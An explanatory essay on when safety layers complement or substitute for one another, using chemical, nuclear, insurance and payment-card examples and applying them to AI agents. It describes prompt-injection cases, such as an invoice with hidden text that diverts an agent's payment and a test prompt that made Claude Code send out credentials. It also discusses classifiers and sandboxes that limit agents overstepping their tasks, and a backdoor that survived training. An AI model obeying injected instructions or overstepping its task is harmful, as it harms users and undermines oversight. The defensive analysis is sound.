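# When organizations mistake complementary safety layers for substitutes

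## What a safety layer does, and when two layers are complements or substitutes

A safety layer, or safeguard, is any measure meant to stop, detect, limit or repair a harmful failure. Chemical plants, banks, hospitals and AI companies run several at once, so that if one fails, another may still prevent harm. Engineers call this defence in depth. It depends on knowing which safeguard stops which failure, but organizations often credit one safeguard with stopping a failure that only another can stop.

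In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as write text) to pay its suppliers. Staff log in with hardware keys, and the agent proves its identity to the bank with a certificate. An engineer proposes also limiting the agent to accounts on an approved list and to $5,000 a day. The finance director refuses because the work would take three weeks and "access is already locked down". A month later, the agent processes an invoice with hidden text saying that the supplier has changed banks, and it sends $80,000 to a thief. No key was stolen and the login checks worked, but the director had wrongly assumed that protection against impostors would also protect against an authorized agent being deceived.

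Stolen keys and deceived agents are two different failure modes, meaning specific ways in which a system comes to do harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the term a little differently, to mean a condition under which a safety technique has a real chance of failing. Both usages describe the same thing. A deceived agent, for example, is a way for harm to happen and also a condition under which a login check gives no protection.

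### The jobs a safeguard can do

Safeguards do four jobs. Some prevent harm by stopping an act before it takes effect, as a login check does when it turns an impostor away. Others detect harm or signs of it by monitoring behaviour during the act or afterwards. Others contain harm by limiting what a user or program can reach or damage, whatever they try to do. The rest help people recover, by reversing a payment, restoring a backup or cancelling a stolen key. Responding to one incident can involve several of these jobs in turn. For example, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) advises operators of AI assistants to detect odd sequences of actions, isolate the affected agent, revoke its credentials, repair the filters and keep the logs for investigators.

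Which job a safety device does depends partly on how people set it up. *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) compares two standard products. A firewall, which controls traffic between a company's network and the outside, blocks suspect connections. An intrusion detection system only sends an alarm to an administrator, who may then end the session. Some versions can act on their own, but in 2007 many commercial products left out this feature because of false alarms. *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 engineering account from the AI company Anthropic, reports that a classifier in the company's programming agent, Claude Code, screens commands before they run and catches about 83% of those in which the agent oversteps its task. The same classifier would not prevent any of those commands if it only checked the logs the next morning.

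Authentication, authorization and containment are easy to confuse because all three concern access. Authentication checks who or what is asking for access, as when a bank checks that a teller is the person on her badge. Authorization decides what an authenticated user may do. The teller's role lets her pay out withdrawals but not approve loans. Containment limits how much can be lost, so the bank never keeps more than a few thousand dollars in her drawer and puts the vault on a timer that she cannot override. If a con artist talks her into paying out money that he has no right to, authentication and authorization don't stop the payment, because her badge is genuine and paying out withdrawals is her job. Containment still limits the loss to the cash in her drawer.

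*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication, authorization and confinement separately in its glossary. To authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request, and to authorize is to grant access to certain information. Confinement means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. Confinement in this sense applies after authorization, since the program already has access to the data. The US standards institute NIST likewise defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, "often as a prerequisite" to access, and authorization as the privileges that someone then grants, but neither definition covers what the user does with that access.

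Authorization overlaps with containment when permissions are narrow. Anthropic observes that an organization can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent can read a database but not write to it. In practice, the two layers differ when a permitted request turns out to be a bad one. The authorization rule can do nothing more by then, and containment still has to limit the damage.

### How two safeguards can relate

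Two safeguards may address the same failure mode, as with two locks on one door or two filters that scan the same emails for the same malicious links. If one filter is out of service for a day, the other still catches most of the links, and an engineer can estimate how many get through.

Safety layers may also address different failure modes. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a design for AI agents in healthcare, rightly presents its four layers as defence in depth, and each layer has a separate task. One labels untrusted text so that the agent is less likely to obey instructions hidden in it. If that fails, a credential proxy keeps raw passwords away from the agent, a network policy blocks data from leaving for unapproved destinations, and a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running programs) limits the damage malicious code can do. Only the first layer addresses whether the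 agent obeys, and each of the others addresses a different consequence, so the hospital does not have four chances to stop the same act. An instruction that made the agent misuse a permitted tool, with data going only to a permitted destination, could pass all three of the later layers.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions. It says that filtering out malicious text treats only a symptom if the agent's authority isn't also limited, and that limiting authority treats only part of the cause unless the system also tracks what untrusted text can influence.

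There is a further possibility, which is that one safeguard works only through another. A smoke alarm in an empty building saves nothing that a fire brigade does not come to save. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu build this dependence into their model of a company under attack. The intrusion detection system raises an alarm for some share of intrusions, but only a manual investigation can confirm one, and only a confirmed intrusion lets the company recover part of its loss. An intruder's chance of getting caught is therefore

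The share of intrusions that staff investigate equals (share of intrusions that raise an alarm × chance that staff investigate an alarm) + (share that raise no alarm × chance that staff investigate anyway).

If a system flags 90% of intrusions and staff follow up half of the alarms and nothing else, they catch 45% of intrusions. If they can recover 60% of the damage from each intrusion they catch, they save 27% of the total. If they follow up no alarms, they save nothing, however good the detector is. The investigators depend less on the detector, since they would still catch an occasional intruder by picking cases at random. An alarm and its responder must both work to provide protection, whereas either of two safeguards against the same failure mode can prevent harm on its own.

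Economists call two activities complements if doing more of one raises the return to doing more of the other, and substitutes if it lowers that return. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, take the definition of complements from the economist Francis Edgeworth. Equitable Growth's *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused*, a comment on automation and jobs, insists that the test concerns the marginal product, what one more unit adds, and not the average. The same caution applies to safeguards. A company that has run two of them for years with few incidents knows how well they perform together, but that record doesn't show what either would be worth without the other.

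Two safeguards against the same failure mode are substitutes by this test. Suppose a failure would cause harm in 10% of years, one safeguard stops 99% of such failures, another stops 90%, and the two fail independently. Used alone, the 90% safeguard cuts the yearly chance of harm from 10% to 1%, a gain of 9 percentage points. Added after the 99% safeguard, it cuts the chance from 0.1% to 0.01%, a gain of 0.09 points. It is worth a hundredth as much because the 99% safeguard already stops most of the failures it would have stopped. If it is expensive, that may be reason enough to drop it.

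An alarm and a responder are complements in the economists' sense. Milgrom and Roberts point out that each complement alone may not be worth its cost, even though the whole set is well worth it. This matters for budgets because reviewers who assess the alarm without responders, and then the responders without an alarm, could easily cut both.

Two safeguards against different failure modes are each worth the same with or without the other, so their benefits add up, and neither "complements" nor "substitutes" describes them well. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu call two technologies complementary when the pair is worth more than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes when it is worth at least as much as the better one but no more than that sum. Taken literally, this definition counts an exactly additive pair as substitutes, even though neither safeguard could do the other's job.

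Safety writers use "complementary" more loosely, both for safeguards that address different failure modes and for pairs in which one safeguard works only through the other. Qi and colleagues call defences complementary when some reduce exposure, some limit what an agent retains, and some keep an attack from spreading. This looser usage is more helpful for deciding whether to remove a safeguard, because in both cases the remaining one cannot take over the job. Anthropic advises that defences "should overlap and complement each other", which means using both substitutes and complements. That is sensible as long as someone keeps track of which are which. Anthropic does so explicitly for its command classifier, which lets through about 17% of overeager actions. The company describes it as a layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one".

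### The coverage table

The same two safeguards can be substitutes against one failure and complements against another. A firewall acts only on traffic from outside, while an intrusion detection system can detect attacks by both outsiders and a company's own staff. The two overlap against outside attackers, but the firewall doesn't help against a dishonest employee. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu find that even when both are well configured, they may be complements or substitutes depending on the company's circumstances. Whether one safeguard can replace another therefore has to be judged separately for each failure mode, using a coverage table that shows how much of each failure mode each safeguard stops.

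The chemical industry uses a similar method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA), in which engineers take one cause and one consequence at a time and ask which safeguards count against that pair. According to *Spotlight on Safety*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), a safeguard earns credit only if it prevents the consequence when it works as designed. It must also be independent of the event that starts the trouble and, according to AIChE's definition of an independent protection layer, of the action of the other layers. The safety consultancy Primatech adds that a safeguard may qualify for one hazard scenario and not for another, and that mistakes in qualifying safeguards are common. Marszal (2023), in *Expanding from LOPA to quantitative bow tie analysis*, traces design errors to the "one-cause, one-consequence" habit. A coverage table also credits safeguards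 scenario by scenario, but it puts the scenarios side by side.

Consider a simple example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Without any safeguards, stolen credentials would cause harm in 10% of years, and misled trusted agents would cause harm in a different 10%.

| Failure mode | Harm with no safeguards | Share that authentication stops | Share that containment stops | Harm that remains |
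|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 10% of years | 99% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Misled trusted agent | 10% of years | 0% | 90% | 1% |
| Both together | 20% of years | | | 1.1% |

Authentication lets through a hundredth of the harm from stolen credentials, leaving 0.1% a year. Containment lets through a tenth of the harm from misled agents, leaving 1% a year. Total expected harm is therefore 1.1% a year, or about one bad year in 91.

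Suppose a manager knows only that 20% of years are at risk, that one safeguard stops 99% and that another stops 90%. The true rate of bad years is 1.1%, but multiplying these figures gives a rate 55 times lower. One hundredth of 20% is 0.2%, and a tenth of that is 0.02%, or one bad year in 5,000. Multiplying treats the two zeros in the table as if they were 99% and 90%. It assumes that authentication also stops 99% of misled agents and that containment also stops 90% of thieves.

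The same error distorts decisions about which layers to keep and which to improve. If the company makes the finance director's mistake, dropping containment and counting on authentication for the whole 20%, it will expect harm in 0.2% of years but get it in 10.1%. If it keeps both layers and can afford to improve only one, authentication looks like the better choice by the manager's calculation, because raising it from 99% to 99.9% appears to cut the risk tenfold. But that would only reduce harm from 1.1% of years to 1.01%, while raising containment from 90% to 95% would reduce it to 0.6%.

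In general form, the error is to take the share of one failure mode that a safeguard stops and apply it to failure modes that the safeguard does not address. In symbols, let pⱼ be the yearly chance of harm from failure mode j, and cᵢⱼ the share of it that safeguard i stops. Expected harm is then

Σⱼ pⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − cᵢⱼ),

which means: for each failure mode, multiply its chance by the fraction that every safeguard in turn lets through, and add up the results. The mistaken calculation gives each safeguard a single number cᵢ, usually its best one, and computes (Σⱼ pⱼ) × Πᵢ (1 − cᵢ). The two agree when each safeguard works equally well against every failure mode. Even the correct formula needs the safeguards in a row to fail independently of one another, which common-cause failure (the failure of several at once for one shared reason) can undo.

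The zero for containment against stolen credentials is too low, because a good sandbox also limits what a thief can do with a stolen login, and Anthropic keeps some credentials out of the sandbox so that no one can steal them from there. But if containment stopped half of the harm from stolen credentials, the total would fall only from 1.1% to 1.05%, because most of the harm comes through the other row.

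The zero for authentication is better supported. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent AI systems, lists credential theft and the manipulation of a legitimate agent as separate threats, and says of the second: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Anthropic met this threat in an internal exercise in February 2026, when an employee ran a prompt in Claude Code at a researcher's ordinary-looking request. The prompt mixed routine steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeat runs. The employee was who they claimed to be, so a stricter login would have changed nothing. Anthropic also writes that where environmental defences are missing, the model's own defences must "pick up the slack". Those defences can do so only for failure modes they cover, and by Anthropic's own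 analysis they had nothing anomalous to catch here.

Dung and Mai provide a larger table that checks seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, using ticks and crosses instead of percentages. They call it exploratory and not exhaustive, but it still helps show which techniques complement each other. Three inexpensive methods that train a model through feedback or supervision share almost all their weaknesses, so stacking them adds little. Two other techniques look like a better match. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a system that only pretends to share its makers' goals, but the debaters might collude. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal patterns that go with concepts such as honesty. Collusion doesn't threaten this technique, but a system that starts pretending early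 does.

Dung and Mai call debate and representation engineering complementary and conclude that together they would prevent almost all the failure modes. According to their summary, representation engineering avoids every listed weakness of debate, including the danger that a model behaves well in training but badly in new situations. But their analysis of the individual techniques lists that danger as a key failure mode of both. The pair therefore leaves a gap that the word "complementary" makes easy to miss. Checking whether at least one safeguard works against each failure mode reveals such gaps, but only among the failure modes that someone thought to list.

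Mistaking complementary safety layers for substitutes is worse than the reverse mistake. It can leave a company exposed to a hazard, while the reverse leads the company to buy a layer it hardly needs. *Misperceiving Interactions Among Complements and Substitutes* (2002), a formal study of firms' choices among activities, similarly finds that misjudging how activities interact costs firms more when the activities are complements, and that firms should spend more on learning about those interactions. The study is about competitive advantage, so it supports the claim about safety only by analogy.

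There are three conflicting views on what an organization should do with this knowledge. The first is that many imperfect layers make a strong defence, and that adding more is the surest way to reduce risk. The second is that safeguards are often close enough in effect for one to replace another. Auditors accept this when they approve a compensating control, which is a safeguard used in place of a required one that the organization cannot apply. The third is that adding a safeguard can make a system less safe. The disagreement matters most when an organization must defend its safeguards in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The views differ on whether layers fail independently, how much of one safeguard's failure mode another covers, and how a new layer affects people's behaviour and existing safeguards.

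## The case for many layers

Supporters of defence in depth point out that every safeguard fails sometimes. Designers overlook things, valves stick and tired operators misread dials. A plant that depends on a single safeguard will have an accident the first time a hazard arises while that safeguard is out of order. With several safeguards, a hazard causes an accident only if it gets past all of them, which should happen far less often.

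### Five levels in a nuclear plant

The nuclear industry has developed this idea in detail. It entered nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud's *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (2017), a paper by engineers at the French utility EDF. A standard account is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Designers gradually placed several physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. A water-cooled reactor typically has four: the fuel material, its metal cladding, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment building. But barriers alone gave too little assurance because they also needed protection. The IAEA therefore groups safety measures into five levels, each with its own purpose.

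| Level | Job | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, sound construction, trained staff |
| 2 | Detect failures and bring the plant back to normal | Automatic limits on power and pressure, regular inspection |
| 3 | Control accidents that the designers planned for | Dedicated safety systems and accident procedures |
| 4 | Limit accidents worse than the designers planned for | Filtered venting, cooling with any fresh water at hand |
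| 5 | Protect people after a large release | Sheltering, evacuation, control of food |

Suppose a coolant pipe is at risk of cracking. Good materials and welding (Level 1) make a crack unlikely, and inspection (Level 2) may find one before the pipe breaks. If the pipe does break, emergency cooling (Level 3) keeps the fuel from melting. If that fails, operators try to restore cooling by other means and keep the containment intact (Level 4). If the containment leaks, the authorities move people away (Level 5).

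Levels 4 and 5 deal with consequences, so they can help even in accidents that nobody foresaw. The IAEA concedes that no design can guarantee that a plant will stay within the conditions its designers planned for. An intact containment building holds back radioactive gas whether a broken pipe or a mistaken command melted the fuel. This is a strong argument for depth, since a coverage table can only include the failure modes that someone has thought of.

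Under the IAEA's version of the doctrine, having several levels of defence does not justify running a plant without one of them. Operators may not use accident management "to excuse design deficiencies at prior levels", or drop evacuation plans because the earlier levels look strong. Prevention comes first because a plant's behaviour becomes harder to predict once it leaves normal conditions, so an evacuation plan can't make up for bad welding, even though evacuation plans and sound welds protect the same people.

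The IAEA also calls the independence of the levels "a key element", warning that a fire, flood or earthquake could both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it. Veneau and his co-authors hold that the Fukushima accident of 2011 confirmed the merits of defence in depth, though they are not neutral, since they are engineers at a company that runs reactors. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), on small modular reactors, keeps all five levels but says that plants need to implement them better, partly by making them adequately independent. Small reactors on one site may share a control room or a pool, which could make them more prone to common-cause failure.

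### Reason's model of aligned holes

In *Human error*, an article for doctors, the psychologist James Reason (2000) objects to the habit of blaming accidents on whoever made the last mistake. People will always make errors, he argues, so an organization should ask how and why its defences failed. His comparison of those defences to slices of Swiss cheese is the best-known image of defence in depth. Each slice has holes that open, close and move about. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, and an accident happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

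Reason traces the holes to two sources. Active failures are the slips and rule violations of people in direct contact with the patient or machine, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers and managers and can lie dormant for years. For example, a nurse might pick up the wrong vial (an active failure) because the hospital buys two drugs in similar packaging and understaffs the ward (latent conditions). Managers can find and fix latent conditions before anyone gets hurt, but the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee.

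The Swiss cheese image explains why imperfect layers are worth having, and why years without an accident are weak evidence that each layer is sound. The holes can also share a cause. At Chernobyl, Reason notes, the operators switched off one safety system after another, so the same few people made holes in several slices. In health care, holes line up more often than they would if they were independent, according to *Swiss cheese model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

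The picture can mislead because it places every slice in the path of every hazard. The finance director's login check was never in the path of a deceived agent. In Reason's terms, the check was a slice with a permanent hole there, and adding more login checks would not have closed it.

### Why one very good safeguard is not enough

If safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them fail together is the product of their separate chances:

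P(all fail) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Dung and Mai compare a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, and harm requires all of them to fail, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. Two of them would match the 1% technique, and three would lower the chance to 0.1%. If the ten always fail together, however, the chance of harm is 10%, the same as with one of them.

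Dung and Mai doubt that an organization could build a single AI safeguard good enough to rely on alone, because every technique depends on fallible people writing code and on hardware that can malfunction. Even if one were good enough, proving it would be difficult. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 uses, engineers need about 3,000 consecutive tests without a failure. They need only about 29 such tests to show that one safeguard fails less than once in 10 uses, and about 299 to show that another fails less than once in 100. If the two fail independently, they will fail together less than once in 1,000 uses.

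The IAEA argues that when a reactor has several independent levels of protection, each component needs only moderate reliability, so engineers can estimate its failure rate from experience. With fewer levels, or levels that depend on each other, each component has to be so reliable that its failures are too rare to provide much data. The IAEA's goal for future plants was less than one severe core-damage accident per 100,000 plant-years of operation. Confirming that from experience alone would take about 300,000 plant-years without such an accident, far more than the world's reactors have accumulated. The IAEA considered much lower accident rates difficult to validate, and therefore called better mitigation "an essential complementary means" of protecting the public.

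The saving in tests depends entirely on the two safeguards failing independently, and testing each one separately cannot show whether they do. Checking this directly would take about 3,000 joint tests, as many as the single safeguard needed. Engineers therefore rely mostly on design to make failures independent. The IAEA's methods include physically separating duplicate systems, so that one fire cannot destroy both, and using different kinds of equipment, so that one design error cannot disable both.

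### Layer of protection analysis, step by step

During the 1990s, chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide more quickly how many layers were enough, using a calculation instead of argument. Before they had LOPA, the decision sometimes went to the loudest or most persistent person in the room, according to *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS).

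Kazarians and Busby (2018), in *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry*, set out the procedure and list typical values. Imagine a vessel whose automatic pressure control can fail, so that the pressure rises until the vessel bursts and kills a worker. Using their values, an analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Set a target. In one typical scheme, an accident that kills one person may happen at most once in 10,000 years.
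2. Estimate the frequency of the initiating event, the failure that starts the trouble. A control loop fails about 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.
3. Adjust for circumstances, such as how often the vessel is in use or how likely it is that someone is nearby. If the vessel runs all year and someone is always there, the adjustment is 1.
4. Identify the layers that count. Here, an operator can respond to a separate alarm, and a relief valve opens if the pressure gets too high.
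5. Give each layer a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when needed. Typical values are 0.1 for the operator's response and 0.01 for the valve.
6. Multiply: 0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.
7. Compare the result with the target.

The vessel only just meets its target. If the burst could kill several people, the target in the same scheme would be once in 100,000 years, and the plant would need another layer that fails at most one time in ten. All these figures are rough. Analysts round to a power of ten and towards caution, so they give a layer that has failed 7% of the time a failure probability of 0.1.

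LOPA can also show that a plant has more critical equipment than it needs. CCPS reports that at least one company used it to considerably shorten a list of safety-critical equipment that had grown on a "better safe than sorry" basis. Adding layers without such a check can create problems besides expense, including the complexity that critics of defence in depth emphasize.

### What counts as a layer

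*Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle*, a paper by the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, notes that LOPA's simple multiplication is valid if analysts follow its rules for what to include. The three original rules require a layer to be effective against the scenario in question, independent of the initiating event and of every other layer in the calculation, and auditable. Kazarians and Busby list seven rules, adding requirements such as protection against unauthorized changes.

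The British guidance *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, where petrol overflowed from a tank and formed a vapour cloud that ignited. Under this guidance, an effective layer must be able to detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time. It must also work without help from another layer. An alarm is therefore only one part of a layer that also includes an operator with enough time to respond and a working valve or pump control.

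The fences, walls and doors around nuclear material help detect or delay an intruder, but someone still has to respond. For this reason, *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* does not treat successive physical barriers as independent layers.

The independence rule excludes some safeguards that look separate on a diagram. If a tank overflows because its level gauge has stuck, an alarm fed by the same gauge does not count as a layer. If the operator missed the normal stopping point, analysts may have to discount the same operator's response to a later alarm. In the simplest form of LOPA, two safeguards that share a sensor, a valve or a person count as one. The third rule, auditability, requires staff to keep testing the layer to confirm that it still works, with drills for people as well as checks on equipment.

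Applied to an overflowing petrol tank, the rules give different answers for different harms:

| Safeguard | Counts against an explosion? | Counts against pollution? |
|---|---|---|
| High-level alarm with nobody assigned to respond | No | No |
| Separate alarm, operator with time to act, separate shut-off valve | Yes | Yes |
| Alarm fed by the gauge whose failure caused the overflow | No | No |
| Bund (a wall around the tank to hold spilled fuel) | No | Yes, if it is sound |
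| Fire protection system | No | Depends on the site |

A bund can keep petrol out of the groundwater, but it does not stop a vapour cloud from forming. A site manager who cited a well-built bund as protection against explosions would be making the same mistake as the finance director.

An analyst using LOPA would have caught that mistake. In the first section's example, misled agents would cause harm in 10% of years without safeguards, and containment stops 90% of those cases. An analyst who also counted authentication, at its 99% success rate against stolen credentials, would calculate 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or harm once in 10,000 years. That matches the pressure vessel's result, but it is wrong here because authentication fails the test of effectiveness. Its multiplier should be 1, which gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 1, or harm once in 100 years. Under the same rules, monitoring doesn't count as a layer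 against the theft if nobody can act on an alert before the money has gone.

LOPA's rules forbid crediting a safeguard with a job it cannot do, but they cover only the scenarios on the list and work only if someone enforces them. After Buncefield, Britain's Health and Safety Executive reviewed a number of early LOPA studies of tank overflows. According to the British guidance, it found analysts who counted the benefit of human tasks twice, assumed too little human error and ignored common-cause failures. Kazarians and Busby add that judging each scenario separately can hide how many scenarios rely on the same few safeguards. LOPA also does not identify hazards, so analysts need another method to supply the scenarios.

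### How AI developers state the doctrine

Dung and Mai report that OpenAI lists defence in depth as a core principle of its approach to safety, and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in planning against misuse of its models. Dung and Mai agree with the general approach, because no known technique makes an AI system safe enough alone. They also cite an experiment in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. The value of combining AI safety techniques depends on which of them share failure modes, but as of 2025 Dung and Mai knew of no earlier work dedicated to that question.

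*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published plans for managing severe risks, quotes one developer's framework, which claims that spreading safeguards through a model means that "if one layer is compromised, others remain effective". This assumes that having several layers makes them independent. Engineers at a nuclear or chemical plant would have to demonstrate that independence. The reviewers gave the framework 10% for its evidence that the measures would be sufficient, and asked for reasons why its defence in depth would work without further measures.

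Anthropic is more specific about its command classifier, for which it publishes a 17% miss rate. That figure fills in one cell of a coverage table, but readers cannot tell from it whether the classifier and the sandbox would fail on the same occasions.

Researchers often state the conditions more fully. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, says that safeguards should rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or learned component cannot defeat them all. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) asks for independent controls, "each covering the failure modes of the others". It also maps the claimed coverage of existing defences onto a grid of seven parts of an agent system and four categories of attack timing. Seven of the 28 cells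 are empty, including three of the four for the model itself. Adding defences to the other cells would leave these seven empty.

Qi and colleagues call the layers around an AI agent "complementary, not substitutable". They note that if an attacker poisons the information an agent takes in, checks on its later actions cannot fully neutralize the attack. This is a good reason to keep every layer, but also a reason not to multiply the layers' failure rates as if each layer could stop the same harm.

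## The case for letting one safeguard stand in for another

Keeping every layer takes money and staff time that might reduce risk more elsewhere. Some safeguards are impossible to apply, for instance when a manufacturer no longer issues updates for an old machine. And a company that insists on every safeguard may never use a valuable system. In its May 2026 account of containing Claude, Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give the model enough access to take down an internal service. It now grants such access routinely, because it would give up more than before by not using capable agents and it has found other ways to limit the damage. On this view, an organization can do without a safeguard if something else does the same job well enough.

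### Insurance, self-insurance and self-protection

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker modelled a person who can spend money in three ways to guard against a possible loss of wealth. Market insurance pays out after a loss. Self-insurance, which resembles containment, makes the loss smaller, as a sprinkler does in a fire. Self-protection, which resembles prevention, makes the loss less likely, as safe wiring does.

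According to the model, market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes. Suppose a shop owner pays a premium of q dollars for each dollar of cover. If another dollar spent on sprinklers shrinks the possible loss by more than 1/q dollars, it saves more than a dollar in premiums. The owner should therefore keep buying sprinklers until

q × (reduction in the loss from the last dollar spent) = 1.

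If insurance costs 5 cents per dollar of cover, the last dollar the owner spends on sprinklers must reduce the loss by $20 to be worth spending. If the premium doubles to 10 cents, a $10 reduction is enough, so the owner buys more sprinklers and less insurance. Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette (2020), in *Are insurance and self-insurance substitutes?*, observed this pattern in a laboratory, where higher insurance prices led people to stop buying insurance and made them more likely to invest in self-insurance.

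Market insurance and self-protection can be complements, a result that Courbage (2001) calls surprising in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*. Insured people may take more care, though one might expect them to stop taking care. To see why, suppose a merchant has $100,000, of which $90,000 is in a cargo with a 60% chance of sinking. An escort costs $5,000 and cuts that chance to 54%.

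- Without insurance, a merchant who hires the escort and still loses the cargo has $5,000 left instead of $10,000. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, the merchant would value the gamble at about $25,100 without the escort and $19,400 with it, and so would not hire one.
- With full insurance at a premium equal to the expected loss, the escort cuts the premium from $54,000 to $48,600. The merchant gains $400 by hiring it.
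- If the insurer charges $54,000 either way, the insured merchant would be paying $5,000 for nothing.

Insurance therefore encourages protection here only if the insurer can see it and rewards it. The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?* quotes a later paper in which Ehrlich and Yong Yin state this condition and consider it unlikely to hold for typical health policies.

The argument for relaxing oversight depends mostly on how prevention and containment interact. Expected loss is the chance of a loss times its size, so reducing one makes reducing the other less valuable. Heinzel and Peter (2022), in *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments*, likewise find that precautions partly substitute for one another when people use several at once. Suppose an AI agent causes $50,000 of damage in 10% of months, and having a person approve its actions would prevent half of these incidents.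 The approvals save $2,500 a month on average. If a sandbox caps the damage at $2,000, they save only $100, which may not cover the reviewer's time.

This works only if the cap holds for large losses. If one incident in ten still escaped the sandbox and did the full $50,000 of damage, the approvals would save $340 a month, more than three times as much as under a perfect cap. *Self-insurance and market insurance substitutability*, by Bourgeon and Picard, makes a related objection to Ehrlich and Becker's 1972 result, which assumed that an accident has a single possible cost. It finds that with several possible costs, insurance and self-insurance may become complements when self-insurance does little to reduce large losses and insurers charge well above the expected payout.

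### Compensating controls in card payments

The payment card industry has a procedure for substituting one safeguard for another. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024), which sets rules for companies that handle card data, lets a company that cannot meet a requirement use a compensating control instead.

The company must first show a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint. In *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*, the Council's Lauren Holloway gives the common example of an old system that the company cannot update. In *All About INFI*, a presentation for the Council, O'Connor and Bloomfield rule out business convenience and poor planning as reasons. The finance director who turned down payment limits because they would take three weeks would probably have failed this test.

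The replacement must then pass several tests:

1. It meets the intent and rigour of the original requirement.
2. It gives a similar level of defence against the risk that the requirement was meant to address.
3. It goes "above and beyond" what the standard already demands. A company can't count a control that it already had to have for the same item, although it may borrow one that the standard requires only elsewhere.
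4. It deals with any additional risk that comes from not meeting the requirement.
5. It works now and in future. A company cannot use it to excuse a task that it skipped two quarters ago.

In the standard's example of an acceptable substitution, a vendor has not yet released an update for a flaw that attackers could exploit over the network. The company separates that part of its network from the rest, lets only the devices that need the vulnerable interface connect to it, and monitors all traffic to it for attacks. If 300 machines could reach the interface before and only three need to, an attacker must now start from one of those three and get past the monitoring. Together, the three measures address the same failure mode as the missing update, which is exploitation of the flaw over the network. They would not fully replace the update if someone could also exploit the flaw with a USB stick.

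The standard's example of a failure concerns administrators' passwords, which a company must encrypt when it sends them over a network. Suppose a company can't encrypt them and instead proposes long passwords and a lockout after several wrong guesses. Those controls protect against guessing, but an eavesdropper who has read the password off the network doesn't need to guess. The replacement would therefore score zero for interception in a coverage table. It also fails the third test, because the standard already requires those controls for passwords.

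Both examples depend on someone having written down what the original safeguard was for. The standard states an objective for most requirements. A company must compare its replacement with that objective on a worksheet that also covers the added risk, testing and upkeep. An assessor reviews every compensating control each year. According to the Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, an assessor who helped design a control may not assess it.

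The same guidance describes a separate route, the customized approach, for companies that could meet a requirement as written but prefer another method. These companies must meet the stated objective and supply their own risk analysis and test results. The PCI rules allow substitution for convenience too, but only with more evidence. The rules set no numerical threshold for a "similar" level of defence, so much depends on the assessor's judgement.

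### Anthropic's trade between oversight and containment

In its account of containing Claude, Anthropic separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do, much as Ehrlich and Becker separated self-protection from self-insurance. The company lets safeguards that reduce either one substitute for safeguards that reduce the other.

Anthropic writes that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight," and it offers a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended. On users' own machines, Claude Code originally asked permission for every command, file change and network connection. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent write only inside the project folder and blocks network access by default, and permission requests fell by 84%.

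Where containment is unavailable, safety depends on defences in and around the model. The model's training makes it less likely to obey hidden instructions, and a feature called auto mode uses the command classifier to approve or block actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval, while other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

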